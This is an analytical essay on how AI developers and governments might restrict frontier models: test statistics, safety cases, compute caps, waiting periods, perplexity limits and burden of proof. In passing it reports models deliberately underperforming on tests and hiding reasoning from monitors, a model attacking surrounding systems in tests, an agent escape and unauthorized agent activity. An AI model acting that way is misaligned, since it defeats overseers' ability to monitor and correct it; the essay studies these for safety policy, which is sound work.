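Breaking into two of the 20 systems does not demonstrate that a model is dangerous, so a regulator who requires a demonstration will allow it, while one who restricts models unless tests rule out the danger will stop it. The second regulator would stop the model even if it failed to break into any of the 20, because a dangerous model could fail all 20 times by chance. She would need at least 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below the 10% threshold, and about 300 if the threshold were 1%.

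More testing narrows the gap between the two rules. With 100 systems, they disagree only if the model breaks into 5% to 15% of them. Arguments about the overall probability of extinction lack this advantage, because nobody knows how to run a larger trial.

OpenAI's actual threshold is less precise. The evidence OpenAI published about Astra includes attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but someone had to judge whether the evidence as a whole amounted to "many" critical systems or satisfied the other condition. "Cannot rule out" is even vaguer, because no finite set of tests can rule out an ability completely. A developer who uses that phrase should specify how many tests and how much effort by the testers would count as ruling it out.

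Requiring this little evidence of danger is most reasonable when the response causes little disruption. OpenAI applies a similar rule to individual alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm interrupts one piece of work. The monitoring is a greater burden, adding an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. A six-month industry-wide halt on equally weak evidence would be much harder to defend, because one mistake would affect everyone.

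The shifting objection is therefore weaker against a response that imposes little burden and addresses a danger nobody has ruled out. Such a response, like the short waiting period in the earlier example, may be worthwhile even if the danger is quite unlikely. If the response imposes a large burden, we again have to ask how likely the danger is.

### Tests that mislead

We can use statistics to estimate how reliably a model succeeds at a test, but not to determine whether the test measures the right thing. A model may do well because its training data contained the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol. It also found and used two flaws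 that nobody had reported, which is stronger evidence of its ability because it could not have memorized them.

Tests can also miss a danger. The July failures in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared only when people inside the company used the model, because the existing pre-deployment tests did not cover them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that warns about extinction from AI, argues that any list of warning signs will be incomplete because advanced AI may act in ways nobody could have expected. MIRI would instead estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeded the benefits. That would cover unlisted dangers in principle, but it requires an estimate of the overall probability of harm, which capability triggers were supposed to make unnecessary.

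A model may also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Astra was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

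When models can hide their abilities, low scores on tests for dangerous abilities become less trustworthy. High scores stay mostly reliable, because a model that breaks into a system during a test is able to do so, whatever its aims. As models get better at hiding abilities, a restriction that requires demonstrated danger will therefore miss dangerous abilities more often. A restriction that applies unless developers rule out danger will take effect more often, perhaps for every advanced model, because nobody will trust a low score.

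Tests of a model's behavior have a similar problem, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would otherwise. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. With its usual safeguards off, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging if it would behave the same way outside a test, but it might have recognized the test. Guidelines that OpenAI published in September call for developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a level would act as a separate trigger for a restriction when a test was no longer informative.

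### Who interprets the results

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who would lose most from a delay therefore have a large say in whether a result justifies one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of whether OpenAI is keeping its restructuring promises, points out that employees also decided how to test the models involved in the July incident and how quickly to resume. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit, which kept control over safety decisions, should answer for those choices.

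Changes inside a company can also affect its test results. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split its Preparedness team's work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says experienced leaders in each field now report to its head of safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that new rules and laws will not be enough without a change in culture.

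OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory capability-based rules that include independent assessments, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. By December it was also proposing thresholds that every developer would have to follow. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

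Independent assessors would face the same ambiguous results but would have less reason to interpret them in the developer's favor. If the same assessors examined every company, no company could gain by choosing a convenient interpretation.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

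*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless somebody had made an acceptable argument for continuing, whereas an ordinary capability trigger lets it continue until a test reveals a danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

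Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The team responsible for a training run would make a case explaining how it had trained the model to behave well and how it would contain and monitor it. Someone from another team would then look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if staff failed to answer a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovered a new flaw that might invalidate the case, the company would begin pausing every run it affected.

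The written dissent is an improvement, because people who want a project to continue are bad at finding reasons to stop it. The vetoes should help too, but less than it may seem. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. But reviewers who work for the same company and read the same document will often miss the same flaws, which makes it more likely that all three miss one.

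The guidelines also leave large gaps. The Indian Express notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the September list would be a great improvement but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that developers will address only the risks on their list.

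If a safety case concludes only that the remaining risk is acceptable, reviewers have to make the whole judgement of proportionality, so the objection that the case merely shifts this judgement to them succeeds. The objection is weaker against the individual claims in the case, because reviewers can check whether agents can escape from a training environment or whether monitors detect planted attacks. A good safety case would identify which claims researchers have tested and which depend on judgement.

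### Accidents as triggers

An incident can also trigger a restriction. OpenAI's September halt followed an actual escape, so nobody had to decide whether a test had measured the model's abilities correctly. An incident can reveal a danger that nobody had anticipated.

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) raise four objections to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's suggestion that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. One, which Vredenburgh also raises, is that an accident would have to be bad enough to change the law without being the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

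- It is doubtful that we may make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.
- People will disagree about what an accident means, and companies that profit from AI may call it a technical fault that they can fix.
- There may be no warning at all, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use public anger about job losses to build support for a ban, although they admit that allowing those losses would also be ethically dubious.

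The moral objection doesn't apply to a developer that tries to prevent accidents and also promises to stop if one occurs, but the other objections do. The severity threshold is particularly hard to set. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and if every such incident halted all training, developers might hardly train at all. But none of the incidents so far would have led to a halt if only deaths counted. And no accident trigger would help if a system could hide its intentions until it was too powerful to stop.

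An accident trigger also depends on people reporting accidents. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It had not disclosed that its agents took over a dormant German wiki, on the grounds that this was not a security incident. If reporting an accident can stop a company's training, its staff have a reason to classify events as harmless.

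Counting near misses would reduce the role of luck. Mowshowitz wants developers to treat an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, because the attempt itself is evidence about the model. The restriction could then take effect before anyone outside the company was harmed. But there would be many more events to classify, and many would leave no trace outside the company.

An incident shows that such a failure can happen, but it may still be unclear how serious it was and whether it will happen again. Complete records can help investigators answer those questions, and OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof logs of agents' activity. But the industry still has no common standard for disclosing such incidents, and OpenAI's own senior safety and alignment leaders decide which of the company's cases need further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses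 new AI misalignment incidents*.

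## Setting limits that do not wait for a verdict on each model

Developers and governments can also set limits that apply to every model of a certain kind, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. Many blood services similarly turn away everyone who has recently visited a malarial region. They lose some healthy donors, but they don't have to judge correctly which travelers are infected.

### The Collingridge dilemma

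In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, we could easily change it, but we can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900, for example, had little reason to keep cars out of town centers, though doing so would have cost almost nothing.

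The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the risk of acting too early or too late. Collingridge's version adds that even if good evidence arrives, it may come too late for us to do much with it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a legislature took two years to judge one model, hardly anyone would still be using that model when it ruled.

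The argument for general limits is that if we can't tell in advance which model will be dangerous, a rule that covers only models known to be dangerous will start too late. But the same uncertainty makes it easy to choose a bad limit. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. Collingridge also relied on decisions that are easy to correct rather than on better forecasts. His dilemma therefore supports early limits much more strongly when they are easy to undo.

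### A cap on computing power

The strictest design is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which may take decades. The draft limits the number of calculations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model.

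- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may do as they like.

These limits are low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computing leads to dangerous abilities, and they think setting the cap too high would have massive negative effects.

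The coalition could verify much of this, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a small number of suppliers. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip), worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, though a developer might get half that in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP but four years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid monitoring but would struggle to break the ban.

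Better training methods would weaken this protection, because developers could get the same ability from less computing. Suppose, as an invented rate, that they need only a third as much each year. To hold ability constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap every year:

cap after t years = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

The cap would be about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. It would fall below 10²² after a little over four years, and two weeks on the 16 hidden chips would then be enough to train a model as capable as the best the treaty allows today.

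This is why the draft also restricts research that would lead toward superintelligence. But research is much harder to police than chips, since a researcher can carry an algorithm in her head. The coalition would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The cap is also a crude measure of danger, because a small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger one that only translates.

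Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, adds that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter" from which the field might not easily recover. If so, Collingridge's dilemma would apply to the treaty as well, because a mistaken cap would be hard to correct by the time we recognized the mistake.

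To justify such burdens, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They would set the cap low because they are uncertain, but their case for having a cap at all depends on an estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% could accept everything they write about chips and still reasonably reject the treaty.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

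Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, according to Diario TI. Regulators would block models that pass the thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. He makes a more definite proposal about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and, in the full form, a model builds its successor without human involvement.

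Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to advance the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. The delay would give human researchers time to study the new model, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Amodei does not think current models can build their successors alone, but thinks they may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

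Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course was to stop. He had understood Amodei to be suggesting a speed of 50, but now thinks 85 would have been a fairer description of the suggestion.

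Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In that model, 60-day waits delay it by about four months in total and 14-day waits by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

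The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose it lets them work two-thirds as fast as the new one would. They then lose 20 days of progress in a 60-day wait, and 120 days over six successive models. If the previous model let them work only a tenth as fast, each wait would set them back 54 days. So a waiting period slows development most when a new model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when people most need time to study it. A fixed annual delay would lack this advantage.

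But slowing development is only useful if people learn something in the meantime. In another invented example, researchers find the same share of a model's remaining serious flaws every 14 days.

| Share of remaining flaws found every 14 days | Found after 14 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| A tenth | 10% | 36% | 49% |

If researchers find half of the remaining flaws every two weeks, there is little reason to wait longer than 60 days. If they find a tenth of the remaining flaws every two weeks, even 90 days leaves half undiscovered. Nobody knows the real rate, but Anthropic could start to measure it by recording when it finds each serious flaw, including those found after the 14 days. Publishing these records would make the waiting period useful as an experiment, which is what Anthropic calls it.

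Outsiders would also need to know that the company had waited. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the engineer's newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. That line is hard to draw because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators could check which projects had used the model, but they would still have to classify the ambiguous ones.

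### A delay without an incident

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January, but not in response to a failed test or an accident. Amodei says the company did not even have a credible concern that an incident had occurred. If it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it will wait longer.

Unlike capability triggers, a delay like this covers the danger that a thief could steal a new model before anyone has tested it. The company gives up at least six weeks of progress in a close race, so the delay is worthwhile only if it uses the weeks well. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than a hundred others, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These figures show that people did a lot of work, but not how much harder the model has become to steal. One serious flaw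 may matter more than thousands of trivial ones. It would be better evidence if hired attackers tried to reach the weights before and after the repairs.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had said in an October document for prospective investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes some delay took place, because a false statement in that document could have legal consequences.

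He is more skeptical of the motive. Anthropic went public 11 days before Amodei's essay appeared and had released new models 10 days before that. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The delay may have helped the company's reputation, but its value for safety depends on whether the weights are more secure in January than they were in November.

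### OpenAI's evolving limit

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, these should concern how well people can monitor the model.

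This is partly a capability trigger, but nobody would have to show that a model could do a particular kind of harm. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

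log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the scores that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on November 22. The last column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
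|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Unlike a computing cap, this limit can stay where it is when better methods let developers pretrain an equally good model with less computing. The coalition in the MIRI treaty has to lower its cap when that happens.

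But perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, because most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might also have allowed GPT-5.2. He also quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If OpenAI is wrong about where the next dangerous abilities will appear, developers could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

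Outsiders can't reproduce the published scores because they come from OpenAI's private code. Scores also depend on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens, so companies would need a shared test that none of their models had trained on. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it compares with people, so someone would still have to decide which score put a model too far ahead of people.

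The proposal leaves the most important choices open. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI has had some time to work on those details, since its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist whose plan for keeping humans in control also requires a cap on the rate of progress, knows no good way to set one. Until OpenAI proposes a number,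 nobody can estimate what its limit would cost or whether it would prevent any harm.

### Rivals and self-interest

All four limits would do less good if other developers ignored them. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

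The usual fear is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the present gap at six to seven months, and at 13 or 14 if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American work. On that view, slower American progress gives them less to copy, and limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

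These estimates are compatible, because a follower will eventually catch up with a leader who has stopped but may never catch up with one who has only slowed down. Even if Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would be longer than the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to 60-day waits. Fear of China is therefore a weak objection to waiting periods but a much stronger one to a long halt by one country. As in the moratorium game, two rivals may each prefer a joint halt and still race if neither trusts the other.

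Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's proposals but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Since no American lead is that long, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, perhaps one like the MIRI treaty. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. If he is right about how long safety work will take, a waiting period of a few months is useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

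Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, welcomed Amodei's September essay but thought his proposals might be an attempt to forestall government regulation. She argued that companies should not decide how much risk society accepts, and that people would trust a slowdown more if governments called for it. Amodei's newer essay partly meets this objection by asking for binding law. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, warned readers about such a law too. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down, and that large companies could keep out competitors through rules only they can afford to follow.

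Le Pogam's point about officials is a good reason for courts and legislatures to supervise the regulator. His point about competition is less convincing when applied to waiting periods, because Amodei's law would not apply to smaller companies, and the company with the most capable model would lose the most by being unable to use it.

### Whether the doubt has only moved

These limits don't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous. But each works only if some other assumption is true, and we can test some of those assumptions much better than others.

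| Limit | What has to be true for it to help | How we could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cap | Computing power roughly tracks danger, and nobody secretly finds much more efficient methods | Compare models' computing power with their results on tests for dangerous abilities; secret research is hard to detect |
| Waiting period | People discover and fix serious flaws while they wait | Record each flaw and the date someone found it |
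| Delay before training | The extra weeks make the next model safer or harder to steal | Have outsiders attack the developer's security before and after |
| Evolving limit | Perplexity predicts dangerous abilities, and monitoring works at the permitted level | Compare scores with abilities across developers, and test whether monitors catch planted misbehavior |

The shifting objection is therefore right that the doubt has moved from the model to the rule. How much this matters depends on how much we give up by adopting the rule. In the earlier break-even example, a short waiting period was worth imposing on every credible estimate of the danger, if it removed at least 5% of the risk. A government could adopt one and use the records to check whether it removes that much. This reasoning doesn't work for the treaty, because we would give up so much under it. Even if we had perfect evidence that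 the cap tracked danger, we would still be arguing about whether the danger was large enough to justify decades without more capable AI.

A mistake in a general rule also affects every model the rule covers, whereas a mistake in testing one model affects only that model. If 14 days is too short to find serious flaws, developers will use every model to work on its successor while it still has flaws that nobody has noticed. A regulator can correct that error for the next model by extending the wait, but lowering a computing cap that was too high won't recall a dangerous model if somebody has already trained it below the cap and published the weights.

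## Assigning the burden of proof and ending a restriction

Suppose a 60-day waiting period ends and researchers still can't tell whether the new model is safe to use. If a regulator has the burden of proving that the model is dangerous, the developer may go ahead. The Wingspread statement would instead require the developer to prove that the model is safe, so the developer would have to keep waiting.

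Reversing the burden of proof changes the decision only when evidence is missing or inconclusive, as it often is for frontier AI. If the evidence clearly shows that a model is safe or dangerous, the decision is the same whoever bears the burden.

Reversing the burden of proof also changes a developer's incentives. A developer that may proceed until somebody finds a danger has little reason to look for one. If it must show safety first, it has a reason to pay for research, but also a reason to make the results look good. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, defended the reversal in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, arguing that whoever creates a danger often holds most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, applies the same reasoning to AI developers. This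 argument is a good reason to make developers supply the evidence, but a weaker reason to stop them whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

### Producing evidence and meeting a standard

A law can specify who must produce evidence without specifying how strong it must be. One law might require developers to test their models and hand over the results, but let them proceed unless a regulator finds something alarming. A stricter law might require them to convince the regulator that the risk is very small. Developers have to produce the evidence under both laws, but only the stricter one stops a model whose results are inconclusive.

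International texts vary in the same way. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this would not endanger people or marine life. Under the much stricter standard in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), activities "should not proceed" where their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Druzin and colleagues want a similar rule for putting AI products on the market. But nobody fully understands the effects of a new general-purpose technology, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would never approve one.

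An invented example shows how the standard can turn a pause into a ban. A government forbids the release of a model until trials show, with 95% confidence, that it tries to escape supervision in less than a stated share of tasks. The developer runs 100 independent trials a day, and the model never tries to escape. If the permitted rate is q, the number of trials needed is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q

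| Permitted rate of escape attempts | Trials needed | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 82 years |
| Zero | No number is enough | Permanent |

The burden of proof and the model's perfect record are the same in every row. The developer could shorten the longer pauses by running more trials at once, but no number of trials can demonstrate a failure rate of zero. A pause that requires such proof is in effect a ban, and a government that wants one should defend it as a ban, which takes a much stronger argument. If the government wants a pause, it needs a standard that a safe model could meet, such as the acceptable level of risk in a safety case. Similarly, American drug law has required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety since 1938, but regulators approve many drugs with known side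 effects.

### Who decides that scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, would reverse the burden of proof for the most powerful systems. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the project had "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

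The signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban, not a temporary pause. Either could turn out to be right, depending on how hard it is to reach a consensus.

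The statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how many scientists would have to agree. Suppose ending the prohibition required three-quarters of experts to put the risk of extinction at 1% or less. The expert forecasters in the 2022 tournament already met that standard, but only about a quarter of the AI researchers who answered the December 2024 survey put the risk that low. The two groups answered somewhat different questions, and neither was asked about superintelligence built under a particular safety plan. Still, whoever chose the experts could largely determine whether the prohibition ended.

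The share of specialists who must agree to lift a prohibition also matters. If a simple majority were enough, developers could take a risk that 49% of specialists considered intolerable. If 95% had to agree, slightly more than 5% could keep the prohibition in force.

The shifting objection applies to the consensus condition, which moves the uncertainty from whether superintelligence is safe to whose opinion counts. This has some advantages, because we can survey experts, whereas we can't run trials to measure the risk of extinction. But agreement is good evidence of safety only if it results from what the experts have learned. They might also agree because worried researchers had left the field, or because most of those who remained worked for companies that wanted the prohibition to end. It would be better to require agreement about particular findings, such as that several independent teams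 had tried and failed to defeat a developer's control methods.

*New statement calls for not building superintelligence* describes an argument about whether anyone could meet such a condition. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He was worried about waiting "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from a finished system, a prohibition might also prevent the research needed to lift it. Researchers could still study weaker systems, but they might not know whether the results would hold for stronger ones.

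One reply is that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, so developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, adds that people rightly called for a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". That is a fair defense of a petition, but legislators who adopted the institute's proposal would have to choose a level of risk, just as those who banned child labor had to choose an age.

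It is also unclear which standard the public supports. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. In a summary quoted under plex's online post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the condition is instead that this be "proven". These standards differ because scientists could agree that a risk was small without having proved it.

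Requiring public buy-in could also keep the prohibition in place after its original justification no longer applied. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but voters still opposed it because they feared for their jobs, the prohibition would continue. It might then be justified on democratic grounds, but not as a precaution.

### The fear of a permanent ban

Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. On each planned launch date, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are still in the future, so a little more delay looks sensible every time. The people in charge may also be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting is less of a risk to them personally, and the same may be true of their successors. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this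 in most cases, and is more concerned about a single body that controls the timing for everyone.

Some philosophers would welcome a very long delay. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for "a million years" before taking irreversible steps such as building AGI. It also cites Bostrom's past conclusion that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Anyone who accepts that calculation would not regard a century-long pause as a failure. The essay adds that governments could legislate an indefinite pause because people had come to fear AI as they now fear human cloning.

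Supporters reply that a global pause would have no fixed length, and that governments would lift it once they agreed that development was safe or that the remaining risk was worth taking. This answers the charge that a pause is a disguised permanent ban, but not the worry about procrastination. If ending the pause requires agreement, any powerful state can keep it in place, and a state that was behind when the pause began may never want development to resume.

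This year's company pauses have been short, but a company loses money every day it stops, and officials deciding whether to extend a moratorium don't face that financial pressure to end it.

Advocates of an international agreement often point to arms control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asks Britain to lead the negotiations. Hunt cites a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. These treaties are good evidence that rivals can agree on limits, but they give little guidance on lifting them, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration and no scientific finding would end it.

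### Whether international law requires action

Druzin and colleagues argue that states are already obliged to address the danger of extinction from AI.

1. Experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival, but many take the threat seriously, and the harm would be irreversible.
2. Under the precautionary principle, this disagreement does not excuse inaction.
3. The principle is part of general international law. It extends beyond the environment, because states have also applied it to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology.
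4. It requires action and does not merely permit it. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
5. Human rights law also requires states to protect people's lives from reasonably foreseeable threats, even if the threats are uncertain, lie years ahead or come from private companies.
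6. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and pass laws to control it, for example by licensing and supervising developers.

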